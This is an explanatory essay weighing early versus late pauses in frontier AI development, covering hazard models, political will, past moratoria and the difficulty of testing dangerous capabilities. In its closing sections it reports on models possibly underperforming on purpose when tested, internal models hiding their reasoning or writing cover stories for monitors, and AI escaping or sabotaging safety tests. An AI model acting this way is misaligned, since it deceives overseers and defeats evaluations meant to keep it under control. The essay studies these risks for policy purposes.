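Safety research enters the model as a stock of knowledge, S. Both kinds of hazard are multiplied by e^(−S), so knowledge gained now also protects against every later model:

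hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level of effort adds 0.0861 to S, which reduces all later hazard by 8.3%.

### What a month of pause is worth

A month of pause has one benefit and one cost. The benefit is the knowledge gained, m, times the hazard still ahead, A. The cost is the hazard of standing still for a month, w. The value of a short pause, per month, is therefore

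v = mA − w

In earlier models, Damon Binder and Bostrom each weigh safety progress against exposure in much the same way. If research achieves nothing, m is zero and a pause only prolongs the danger.

At the start of the takeoff, m is 0.0861, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235, so v is about 0.117. A 12-month pause reduces total hazard by less than 12v, because each month of research acts on hazard that earlier months have already reduced. The exact multiplier is (1 − e^(−12m))/m, or 7.48 effective months. The reduction is therefore 7.48 × 0.117, or about 0.875, which lowers total hazard from 1.386 to 0.511 and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

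Both percentages are inputs, so they aren't evidence that a year's pause would nearly halve the risk. The AI Futures Project had guessed that a full-speed takeoff would carry a 75% risk, and that the risk would be about 40% if outside assessors estimated the danger from each company and the government capped it. Gan treated that second arrangement as if it were a 12-month pause at the start, and chose m to make the result 40%. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

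The more informative result is how the value changes with the starting date. Gan's formulas give these values along the full-speed path:

| Month the pause starts | Hazard still ahead (A) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Value of a month (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

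The value of a month of pause falls by only a quarter over the first year, then drops to zero by month 15.9 of 18, after which pausing makes a catastrophe more likely. Capability rises slowly at first, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. By then the current AI model is dangerous to keep running, and new knowledge has less future danger to reduce.

In this scenario, a pause stops being useful two months before the end, so anyone who plans to stop at the last moment would stop too late. Using the pause well doesn't extend this deadline by much. The value of pausing stays positive until month 16.7 if the developer moves its capability research chips to safety, and until month 14.8 if it stops research and gives all its chips to customers.

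These dates depend on the guesses about how fast research produces knowledge and how steeply danger rises, but not on the 75% figure. If the full-speed risk were 10%, A and w would shrink in the same proportion, and v would still change sign in the same month.

### Does better research later change the answer?

The calculation so far assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout the takeoff, which supporters of a late pause deny. Gan therefore tries a version in which stronger models triple this productivity by the end of the takeoff, and another in which half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies to the final models.

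In this comparison, the pause still lasts 12 months, but the developer moves its capability research chips to safety, so knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as in the worked example. The probability of catastrophe without a pause is 75% in every row.

| Research productivity by the end | Early knowledge that still applies | Best starting month | Fall in risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Fall in risk at the best start |
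|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | all | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| triples | all | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| unchanged | half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| triples | half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only if productivity triples and half the early knowledge is lost. Even then, it lowers the risk only from 30% to about 27%.

Tripling productivity doesn't move the best date by itself, for two reasons. First, a year of concentrated safety research at the start already removes about 89% of the hazard that follows, so better research later could remove little more, even with the tenfold gain that Tom Davidson suggested. Second, productivity rises with capability, which barely increases for months. At month 9.2, research in the tripling scenario is only about 22% more productive than at the start. Most of the improvement and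 most of the danger arrive in the final months.

The case for waiting is stronger for someone who expects only one short pause than for someone who can stop for a year. A pause of a few weeks removes only a small part of the hazard, which leaves more for better research to work on. Gan also acknowledges that rising productivity can make a later month worth more than an earlier one.

A slower takeoff also strengthens the case for waiting. If the takeoff lasts 36 months, half of early knowledge is lost, and productivity stays constant, the best time to start is month 21.3, for a gain of about one point. If productivity triples instead, the best time is month 26.1, for a gain of about six points. If all early knowledge still applies, month 0 remains the best time to start.

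In Gan's scenarios, what a developer does during the pause makes far more difference than these changes in its starting date. In a separate comparison, a one-year pause lowers the risk by 54.8 points if the developer uses the freed chips for safety work, but by only 12.3 points if it uses every chip to serve customers, even if that pause starts at its best date.

### A limit that is already broken

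A government might promise both to reduce the total risk and to keep each month's risk below a limit. In Gan's main example, the limit is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about a 4.8% monthly chance of catastrophe, and AI development at full speed passes it at month 13.1. A pause at month 14 would still lower the total risk, but it would come after almost a month above the limit, which later research can't undo.

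A pause keeps the promise only if it begins before the hazard exceeds the limit, the existing model stays under the limit while development is stopped, and the pause produces enough knowledge to keep every later model under it. All of this has to happen within the lead over a rival, which Gan sets at 12 months.

If research productivity triples and half of early knowledge is lost, no starting date satisfies all three conditions at the monthly hazard limit of 0.0492. Even a pause that began immediately would have to last 35.5 months. With a looser limit of 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 work. Later pauses fail because the hazard has already passed the limit, and earlier ones fail because research is still less productive and too much of the knowledge is out of date by the end.

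In Gan's main scenario, where early knowledge doesn't go out of date, the developer can keep the strict limit by using every chip for safety research in the first year, then following its original development path a year late with all spare chips still on safety. Because computing power keeps growing during that year, the original pace needs only an eighth of the chips instead of half. The plan leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe, or 8% if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. But customers get no AI services for 30 months, and if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can keep both the limit and the one-year deadline.

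### Why the two models disagree

Bostrom would pause once AGI exists. In Gan's model, takeoff ends at roughly that point, and pausing has already become harmful. They disagree partly because they make different assumptions about safety research, but where in AI development they place the danger matters at least as much.

In Bostrom's model, all the danger from AI is still ahead when the pause begins, and the only harm from keeping the system in the laboratory is the ordinary deaths that occur meanwhile. In Gan's main scenario, the danger ends when top-expert-dominating AI arrives, so it is nearly over when the pause begins, and the model the developer is holding has a state hazard of about 0.6 a month. When Gan adds danger that continues after the takeoff, delaying development late in the takeoff becomes more worthwhile.

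The choice between an early and a late pause depends on how safely a company can hold a nearly superhuman AI. If the company can contain it reliably, and most of the danger comes from releasing it, Bostrom's late pause makes sense. If the AI could escape or sabotage its own safety tests, the pause needs to begin while models are still fairly harmless.

### What neither model includes

Neither model directly compares pausing now with pausing near the dangerous capability threshold. In Bostrom's model, people cannot lengthen the time before AGI, and Gan's model starts only at the Automated Coder milestone. A pause at month 0 of Gan's model is early in the takeoff but late in calendar time, and people who place the threshold at the start of takeoff would call it a late pause.

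Extending Gan's reasoning to before month 0, the start of takeoff, doesn't give much reason to pause sooner. The hazard during a pause is already tiny at month 0, so pausing earlier can hardly reduce it. A month of pause now would also be worth less than a month at the start of takeoff if today's models are less useful for safety research, or if what researchers learn from them applies less well to later models. The argument for pausing now has to rest on something else, such as doubt that anyone will notice when month 0 arrives. Gan's regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is but does know how capable and how dangerous each model is, which real regulators don't.

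Neither model allows a pause to change political will. Bostrom lists the loss of willingness after a premature pause but leaves it out of the equations. Gan includes a fixed 12-month lead, assumes that developers follow the rules, and leaves agreements between countries to a companion paper. In both models, a pause planned for later is certain to happen.

That certainty matters because the gains from waiting are small. In the most favourable row of Gan's timing table, pausing at month 9.2 lowers the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for pausing at month 0. If waiting made the pause even 7% less likely to happen, the expected benefit of waiting would be smaller than that of pausing immediately. With the slower takeoff, the pause would have to become about 13% less likely. But if governments are less likely to agree to an early pause, or if an early pause uses up the willingness to hold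 a second one, waiting is better by the same arithmetic.

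## Does pausing early use up political will or build it?

Many people who favor waiting fear that an early pause would make a later one less likely. Others expect an early pause to make the next one easier. No government has yet stopped frontier AI development, so both sides are predicting how voters and politicians would react to something they have never experienced. The closest evidence comes from temporary pauses in other technologies.

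### How will could run out

The simplest version of the worry assumes that political will is a fixed stock. Every month of pause burdens somebody, and voters, companies and governments will accept only so much burden in total, so each month used now leaves one fewer for later. Davidson, who made the tenfold claim, says he has normally thought in terms of "limited chips to spend on pausing". He finds this reasonable for people who worry about irresponsible developers catching up, or about people alive today who want to survive long enough to benefit from AI. The first concern is about the lead over those developers, which shrinks during a one-country pause whatever the public thinks. The second is closer to political will, because people alive today can vote.

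A pause might also cause a backlash if people see no disaster and decide that the danger was imaginary. This is hard to avoid because outsiders can't tell whether the pause prevented a disaster or there was none to prevent. Davidson is more concerned that people would see nothing useful come out of a pause today. Researchers can partly control that by choosing work that will produce results in time and publishing it.

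Advocates could also lose credibility, even if no pause happens. If safety researchers say that AI is dangerous enough to stop and the next few models are harmless, politicians may ignore the next warning. One participant in an online discussion feared that people would associate an AI pause with overreaction. The same person thought it stupid to blame anyone for preparing sensibly for a danger that never arrived, but noted that politicians know newspapers do this.

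Some people already ask for less than they want for this reason. Connor Leahy and a co-author, Gabe, discussed pauses with AI safety researchers, investors and politicians. They write that too many of these people thought stopping would be great but infeasible, and so argued for something milder to be taken seriously. Leahy and Gabe object to this habit. It can also be self-defeating, because a policy looks less feasible when its supporters keep quiet about it.

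### Shulman's case for waiting

The researcher Carl Shulman gave the best-known statement of the scarcity argument in a July 2024 interview with the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. He supported the 2023 statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but not the open letter asking for a six-month pause. His main reason, which is also behind most arguments for a late pause, was that extra months matter most when AI is speeding up its own development. He said that "to the extent you have a willingness to do a pause," it will have much more impact later.

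He added that pausing early, especially voluntarily, might mean losing the chance to pause later. If only the companies whose leaders signed the extinction statement paused, the least worried companies would gain influence, and the cautious ones would have less of a lead to use when it mattered. The same would apply if only the more cautious countries paused.

Shulman also made an argument about political capital, which his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put more simply. At any given level of public concern, people who fear AI should ask for measures that add a lot of safety and do little to annoy people who don't share their fear. A six-month moratorium does badly by this standard, because it would infuriate people who want AI's benefits quickly and might add little safety. Shulman agreed and said a pause would be "quite far down the list" of things he would ask of policymakers. He preferred to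 see more alignment research and to give governments the ability to supervise AI companies and limit disastrous corner-cutting. He also liked President Biden's executive order, which required developers to report on training powerful new models.

Shulman said in 2024 that he might think differently about a binding international agreement backed by all the great powers, and Holly Elmore says he has since told her that he was objecting to unilateral pauses. Even so, he would apparently prefer to have that agreement later, when AI is close to automating AI research. If Kokotajlo's estimate of full automation by the end of 2028 is about right, the time Shulman would prefer may be close to now.

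Part of Shulman's case also conflicts with the idea that political will is a fixed stock. He expects the political momentum for action to be "much greater" once there is clear evidence of spectacular capabilities. If so, most of the will for a late pause doesn't exist yet, and pausing today can't use it up. On his account, an early pause is hard to get because few people are convinced, and a late one will be easier. That is a good reason not to put all available effort into an early pause, but it doesn't follow that getting one would prevent another.

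### Why a first pause might lead to a second

Grace disputes the idea of "pausing credit". She thinks a pause now would greatly increase the chance of another one, for three reasons. First, governments would have built the machinery for pausing. Second, they would have practice, and she would not want anybody to attempt the most important action in the world for the first time when it matters. Third, she thinks much of the public dislikes AI but feels powerless because it believes nobody can stop technological progress. Seeing an institution stop it would show people otherwise.

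Grace thinks the belief that stopping is impossible is itself an obstacle. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she asks what exactly makes coordination so hard, given that four of the people supposedly trapped in the arms race say AI is a huge and imminent risk to humanity.

A reader replied to Grace that governments could build most of this machinery without pausing. For example, they could work out how to verify a pause, which the reader thought urgent even though the best time to pause was probably more than a year away. The reader also disagreed with Grace about the main obstacle, which they thought was that few people expect AI to become dangerous soon. A successful pause would not change that belief, though more capable AI might. The reader seems right about the machinery. But preparation can't supply the other two things on Grace's list, because a government that has only prepared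 to pause has neither paused nor shown anyone that it can.

Wei Dai similarly asked Davidson why he assumed there could be only one pause. Davidson accepted that a pause today might make a later one more likely, and Dai accepted that the right time to pause becomes unclear if there is only enough political will for a single short one. They still disagree about whether a pause with today's models would produce anything that people would value afterwards.

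The main evidence for Grace's side comes from research on American presidents. In *AI coordination needs clear wins*, Hubinger (2022) writes that presidents who get laws through Congress tend to become more popular and pass more laws, because people see them as able to get things done. He argues that many people are wrong to think of influence as something to save for when it matters most.

This is only moderately good evidence about AI. A popular president with a large majority will probably succeed both early and late, so the first success may not explain all of the pattern. Passing a law is also a different kind of success from passing one that people are still glad of two years later. Hubinger says that trying and failing has the opposite effect, so he recommends starting with small, achievable agreements, and an early pause isn't one. One reader added that winners need time to consolidate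 their new influence before trying something bigger.

The quality of the first pause may matter more than its timing. *We're not ready* expresses hope, with very low confidence, that even a ban with weak enforcement and no limits on hardware would help, because it would show other countries how seriously the government took the threat. The essay contrasts this with a pause based on executive orders, which the next party in power would probably overturn. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which Shulman had praised, in January 2025.

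### A worked illustration

Some invented numbers show how much depends on whether an early pause makes a later one more or less likely. Suppose that political will allows six months of pausing in total, and that a month of late pause is worth three months of early pause. There are two plans:

- **Wait.** Save all six months for one late pause, which happens with probability q. On average this is worth 6 × 3 × q = 18q early months.
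- **Use two months now.** This is worth 2, plus a later four-month pause that happens with probability r. On average the total is 2 + 4 × 3 × r = 2 + 12r.

If q is 0.3, waiting is worth 5.4, and pausing now is better if r is above about 0.28, so an early pause that left the chance of a later one unchanged would be slightly better than waiting. If a late month is worth ten early ones, waiting is worth 18 and pausing now is worth 2 + 40r, so r has to exceed 0.40. Pausing early would then be better only if it made a later pause more than a third more likely.

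More generally, if a late month is worth k early ones, pausing now is better when

r > 1.5q − 1/(2k)

| Chance of a late pause if everyone waits (q) | Chance needed after an early pause (r), if a late month is worth 3 | The same, if a late month is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | any | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Waiting looks best to people who are confident that the late pause will happen. If the late pause is more likely than not, pausing early is the better choice only if it makes the late pause more likely. If the late pause is very unlikely, two months now are worth having even if they slightly reduce its chances, unless late months are extremely valuable. But however valuable late months are, the chance of a late pause after an early one (r) never has to be more than one and a half times the chance without one (q), because waiting provides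 six late months instead of four.

This comparison depends heavily on the fixed total of six months. If people who had paused for two months would still accept six more later, then with q at 0.3, pausing now would be better whenever r was above 0.19 (if each late month is worth three early ones) or 0.27 (if each is worth ten). The illustration also counts only research. If stopping at all near the threshold matters much more than how long the stop lasts, the better plan is whichever makes a late pause more likely.

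### Losing the pause by arguing about its date

The illustration assumes that somebody can choose to pause now, but campaigners can only ask. Elmore argues that quibbling over the exact date could reduce the chance of any pause, and Davidson, who would rather pause later, thinks this is a reasonable concern. Elmore thinks no one can reliably time a political demand, so anyone who wants a pause at any date has to start asking now. She also expects the idea to become more popular as more people hear of it.

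Others replied that campaigners could ask now for a pause that begins at an agreed trigger, and that demanding an immediate pause might alienate people who would support one later. Elmore answered that these people had never offered their support.

Most campaigns for an early pause would probably fail, so the effect of failure on the chance of a late pause matters most. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a campaign has a 10% chance of getting the two-month pause, and that a late pause would have a 30% chance without the campaign. If failure cuts that 30% to 25%, the campaign is not worth running unless a successful early pause would make the later one almost certain. If failure raises it to 35%, because more people have heard the argument, the campaign is worth running even if an early pause would rule out a late one. Hubinger's point about failed attempts suggests that failure would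 lower the chance of a late pause, while Elmore expects failure to raise it, but neither has evidence from AI.

Another participant in the debate thought the dilemma would rarely arise, because a government is very unlikely to pause AI until the public cares much more about it than it does today. By then, AI will probably be close to the point where a pause is most useful. If so, campaigning now would mostly lay the groundwork for a later pause. This is plausible, but a scandal that has little to do with dangerous capability could make the public care sooner.

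### What happened after earlier moratoria

If political will is in fixed supply and pausing uses it up, one moratorium should make the next harder to get. The histories of nuclear testing, recombinant DNA and risky virus research provide a rough test of this prediction.

| What stopped | When | Who stopped it | Had it already done harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | November 1958 to September 1961 | The US, the Soviet Union and Britain, informally | Yes |
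| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 to February 1975, with rules in July 1976 | Scientists, voluntarily | No |
| Experiments to make bird flu spread between mammals | January 2012 to January 2013 | Flu researchers, voluntarily | No |
| Some research on flu, SARS and MERS viruses | October 2014 to December 2017 | The US government, by withholding funds | No known outbreak |
| "Dangerous gain-of-function" research | From May 2025, with a funding ban in July 2026 | The US government, by withholding funds | Disputed |

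All of these stops actually happened, so they can't show how often people campaigned for one, failed and lost their credibility.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to combine genes from bacteria with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned to object because he was afraid that such genes could get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg could not be sure that his staff were safe, so he postponed the experiment.

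By the summer of 1973, other researchers had put new genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In July 1974 Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria a type of antibiotic resistance they did not already have, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other.

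*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that everyone complied with the pause. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under strict rules, despite some loud objections. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those rules in July 1976.

The danger from recombinant DNA research turned out to be minimal. Berg and Singer count millions of experiments in the 20 years after the moratorium, with no documented harm to public health. The moratorium is therefore a good test of what happens when people pause early and the feared harm doesn't occur.

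Fredrickson, who directed NIH when it issued the rules, describes half a decade of recriminations after Asilomar. Townships, states and Congress drafted bills to control the research, and opponents asked courts to ban it entirely. Many of these people thought the scientists had resumed too quickly, which is not the kind of backlash that supporters of a late pause predict. The scientists had made the public more worried by announcing that their work might be dangerous, and they found it harder to restart than they had expected.

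None of the proposed laws passed, according to the National Library of Medicine's history, *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. NIH relaxed its rules as evidence accumulated, and by 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated. Berg and Singer think that scientists benefited from having been cautious and open. Both had helped to organise the conference, so they were judging their own work, but there is little sign that the false alarm ruined anyone's credibility. Decades later, Berg and another organiser, David Baltimore, signed a similar appeal about gene editing, as Xconomy reported in *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*. In 2008, however, Berg doubted that a conference like Asilomar could happen again, according to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*.

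An AI pause would require much more than the 1974 letter did. The letter covered a few kinds of experiment for seven months, and biologists had plenty of other work to do. NIH paid for most of the research and could cut off funding to anyone who ignored the rules, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. AI companies have private investors, large revenues and rivals abroad. Biologists could also show that their experiments were safe by doing them carefully in small quantities, which AI developers can't quite do because a dangerous model might behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

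### Nuclear tests

The moratorium on nuclear testing came after a great deal of harm. By 1961 governments had exploded about 200 nuclear bombs, two of them on Japanese cities and most of the rest in the atmosphere, according to Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* (2011). The US, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban.

The moratorium was fragile from the start, because the nuclear weapons establishments were pushing hard to resume testing. The negotiators got stuck on how to check compliance, as the Arms Control Association describes in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The Americans wanted inspections, and the Soviets wanted to sign a treaty before discussing them. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* suggests that the Soviets feared inspectors would find out how far they had exaggerated their arsenal. France,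 which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. That May the Soviets shot down an American spy plane, and the talks collapsed and did not recover before Eisenhower left office.

On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly began an extensive series of nuclear tests, and the US followed two weeks later. Such a series takes time to arrange, so the Soviets had presumably been preparing while the moratorium was still in force.

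The moratorium's failure did not use up the will for an agreement. Less than two years later, on 5 August 1963, the three countries signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But the moratorium may not deserve much of the credit, since Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* attributes the treaty to public alarm about fallout after testing resumed. If this is right, people acted because the fallout came back, not because they had got used to a pause.

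The moratorium years may still have helped by showing the negotiators what they could not agree on. The 1963 treaty avoided the argument about inspections by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. As a result, the arms race continued through underground testing. A ban on releasing frontier AI models would have the same weakness if companies could keep improving them internally.

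Of all these cases, this one most resembles an international AI pause, because military rivals had to trust each other without good ways to check compliance. It suggests that an informal pause can last almost three years and that a treaty can still follow its collapse. It is less encouraging for anyone hoping to gain time with a brief voluntary pause, because outsiders can catch up during the pause and whoever plans to break it first can use the time to prepare.

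### Risky virus research

American governments and researchers have several times stopped gain-of-function experiments, which give a virus or other pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily or killing more of its victims. These experiments may help scientists prepare for pandemics, but could also start one if the pathogen escaped.

In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to stop trying to make H5N1 bird flu more transmissible between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for a year. In 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for similar work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. A system for reviewing individual projects replaced this pause in 2017 (Reason, 2025). The Biden administration then wrote a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

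On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered a new pause in funding for gain-of-function research, to last until the government had a "safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy" (Axios, *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research*, 2025). Officials had 120 days to write that policy and took more than 14 months. The NIH announced the result in July 2026 under the title *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, and called it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function work. The ban on federal funding was due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

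Political will did not run out in this case, since each pause on gain-of-function research was broader than the one before and the latest has no end date. Earlier attempts also seem to have shaped later ones. *US-funded gain-of-function research paused for stiffer oversight* (Serebrov, 2025) called Trump's order a throwback to the Obama administration. The new policy also sets up an independent body to review research proposals, which critics had complained that Biden's policy lacked (Zimmer and Anthes, *New York Times*, 2025).

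Covid-19 may explain more of this than precedent does. The White House justified the 2025 order by asserting that laboratory incidents probably caused both Covid-19 and the 1977 Russian flu, though many scientists think Covid-19 came from animals. The 2012 and 2014 stops were narrower and came before the pandemic. As with nuclear testing, the strongest measure came only after the harm, with the permanent ban following millions of deaths from a disease that the government blamed on a laboratory.

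The US government has had several rounds of practice at regulating high-risk pathogen research, but its rules are still unclear. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report, quotes the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight but thinks officials could apply the new rules either too loosely or too strictly. Forty projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

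A hasty AI pause could go wrong in the same way, by stopping a lot of harmless work and annoying experts who would have supported a better one. But the US government could impose these stops easily because it paid for the research. The 2026 policy does not cover privately funded work, and officials are only considering how to regulate it. Almost all frontier AI development is privately funded, so a pause would need new laws or emergency powers, and far more political will.

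### The comparison with Covid

None of these moratoria disrupted the public's lives much. Most people would not have noticed that biologists had stopped joining virus genes to plasmids. Covid restrictions, however, affected everyone, and a reader cited them to challenge Grace's claim that doing something once makes it easier to do again. Because of the politics of the pandemic, the reader was not sure that the world is as prepared for another pandemic as it was in 2020.

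Another reader objected that lockdowns became unpopular because they disrupted daily life, while an AI pause would disturb almost nobody. Someone else said that next time a government could copy and improve on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and mass-produce vaccines quickly. The first reader agreed that scientists had learned a lot, but thought that public attitudes had got worse and that opponents had had years to organise. This reader thought a first attempt helps a second only if people still believe afterwards that it was effective, fair and worthwhile, but was much less sure that the comparison applied to AI. The participants relied mostly on personal impressions, though one recalled, with low confidence, research suggesting that scepticism about science was about as common as before 2020.

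The Covid example separates governments' ability to act from their permission to do so, which Grace groups together. After Covid, governments may have had more ability but less permission. An AI pause might have the same effect if it were expensive. It would be much milder than a lockdown because existing models would keep running, but it could still be expensive if investment collapsed, as wolajacy fears. People who lost jobs or savings when AI shares fell would notice the pause, and AI companies would have the money and motive to keep reminding them of it.

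### False alarms and windows of attention

Studies of disaster warnings differ on whether people stop listening after a false alarm. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that more Americans died in tornadoes where recent warnings had more often been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, studied coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricane warnings in the summer of 1996. The first hurricane came ashore in North Carolina, so the warning was a false alarm for people further south, but this had little effect on who evacuated for the second.

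One possible explanation is that a tornado warning gives people a few minutes and little information, while people facing a hurricane can watch it approach and judge for themselves. If so, an early AI pause would hurt the credibility of later warnings less if the public could see the evidence behind each one than if people had to trust the same experts who had been wrong before. Applying weather research to AI is a stretch, though, partly because no industry lobbies people to ignore tornado warnings.

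Political scientists have also studied how long public attention lasts. Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described a cycle in which people suddenly become alarmed about a problem, realise what solving it would require, and lose interest, often before it is solved. John Kingdon (1984), in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, argued that big changes happen when people recognise a problem, somebody has a solution ready and the politics are favourable, and that these windows soon close if nobody uses them.

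This weakens the case for saving political will. If attention fades whether or not anyone uses it, a government that declines to pause during one window gains no extra will for the next, and it has to hope that another window opens before AI crosses the threshold. Kingdon's account also supports Elmore's view that an alarming incident would help the case for a pause mainly if people had already heard of the idea. But it doesn't support asking for the largest possible pause at every opportunity, because a window is also the best time to pass smaller measures that last.

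Backlash remains the most serious of the three worries, and it depends partly on how a government designs the pause. In the discussion about overreaction, another participant suggested saying beforehand what the pause is for and what would count as success, such as a certain amount of safety research. Then a quiet six months would not look like proof that there had been nothing to fear. The biologists of 1974 did something similar when they asked for a stop until a conference could assess the risks, and they held it seven months later.

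## Can anyone tell in advance where dangerous capability begins?

Saving political will for a late pause only helps if somebody can tell when to use it. They need to know how capable the best models are, and how much more capable a model would have to be to cause a catastrophe. To plan ahead, they also need to know how fast AI is improving. Researchers have four main ways to find out:

- **Capability tests.** Testers give a model tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and record how often it succeeds. They can miss abilities that the tasks didn't bring out.
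- **Trend extrapolation.** Forecasters plot past scores and extend the line. They go wrong if the pace changes, or if danger depends on something the scores don't measure.
- **Expert forecasts.** People who follow the field estimate when AI will reach a milestone. Many of them rely on the same few trends, so they can all be wrong together.
- **Risk assessment.** A company or outside reviewer combines test results with other evidence, such as how well a model's safeguards work, and judges how likely a catastrophe is. The answer depends on judgement calls, often by people whose employer wants to continue.

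None of these directly measures the threshold for dangerous capability. Whether a model could cause a catastrophe also depends on conditions outside the model, such as how quickly firms fix flaws in their software.

### What tests leave out

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests frontier models, publishes a widely used measure called the *time horizon*. *METR Time Horizons*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, explains the method. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a 12-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert 12 hours.

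The same test results can give different horizons, depending on the calculation. In March, METR (2026) described many reasonable changes to its method. Most of them lowered recent 50% horizons, and they often raised 80% horizons. METR had also just fixed a mistake in its own calculation.

A bigger problem is that a model may be able to do more than testers get it to do. Its results depend on the tools they provide and how long they let it work. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects results from simulated networks on which the UK's AI Security Institute tests hacking. Most of the models had a budget of 100 million tokens, which are short pieces of text. The much older GPT-4o stopped making progress long before it reached 10 million, so a tester who kept to a budget that suited GPT-4o might underrate its successors.

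A low success rate isn't always reassuring either. If an attack works in 5% of independent attempts, somebody who tries it 100 times has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

Models can also improve after testing, because developers can train them further and users can give them better tools. Further training made a large difference to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Outsiders had results from an early version, which was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and from the April version, which was much better. Epoch AI thinks that some people who doubted Anthropic's warnings were right about the early version but didn't know that the April version was better.

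A model that recognises a test might also hide some of its ability. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI to review the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and assurances from OpenAI made METR more confident. But METR warned in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the approach would need considerable work as models improved.

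This check may already be weakening. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

### When the tests are too easy

Even a cooperative model is hard to measure once it gets nearly everything right. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models took two years to go from scores in the low single digits to nearly full marks on SWE-bench, a standard test of fixing real software bugs. METR has a similar problem because few of its tasks are long enough. It could say only that Mythos Preview worked for "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Based on that result alone, the true figure could have been 20 hours or 100.

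Easy tests can hide a large jump in capability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked similar at first partly because both scored close to the maximum on many of the tests used to compare them. Harder tests later revealed the gap. The AI Security Institute has been making its hacking tests harder since 2023. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up. On one of the institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed it.

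Some abilities have no good test. Epoch AI could not find a benchmark for discovering software flaws that still separated the best models. It looked instead at how many serious flaws 21 organisations had recorded, which was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free usage for the search, so some or most of the increase may have come from more searching. In curl, an unusually well-checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Two months after the model's release in April, it was still unclear how much better it was at finding flaws, one of the two hacking skills Anthropic had warned about.

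The same difficulty affects the abilities that matter most for takeoff. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills models need for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

### How surprising was recent progress?

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). The jump was in exploiting known flaws, which most of the tests measure.

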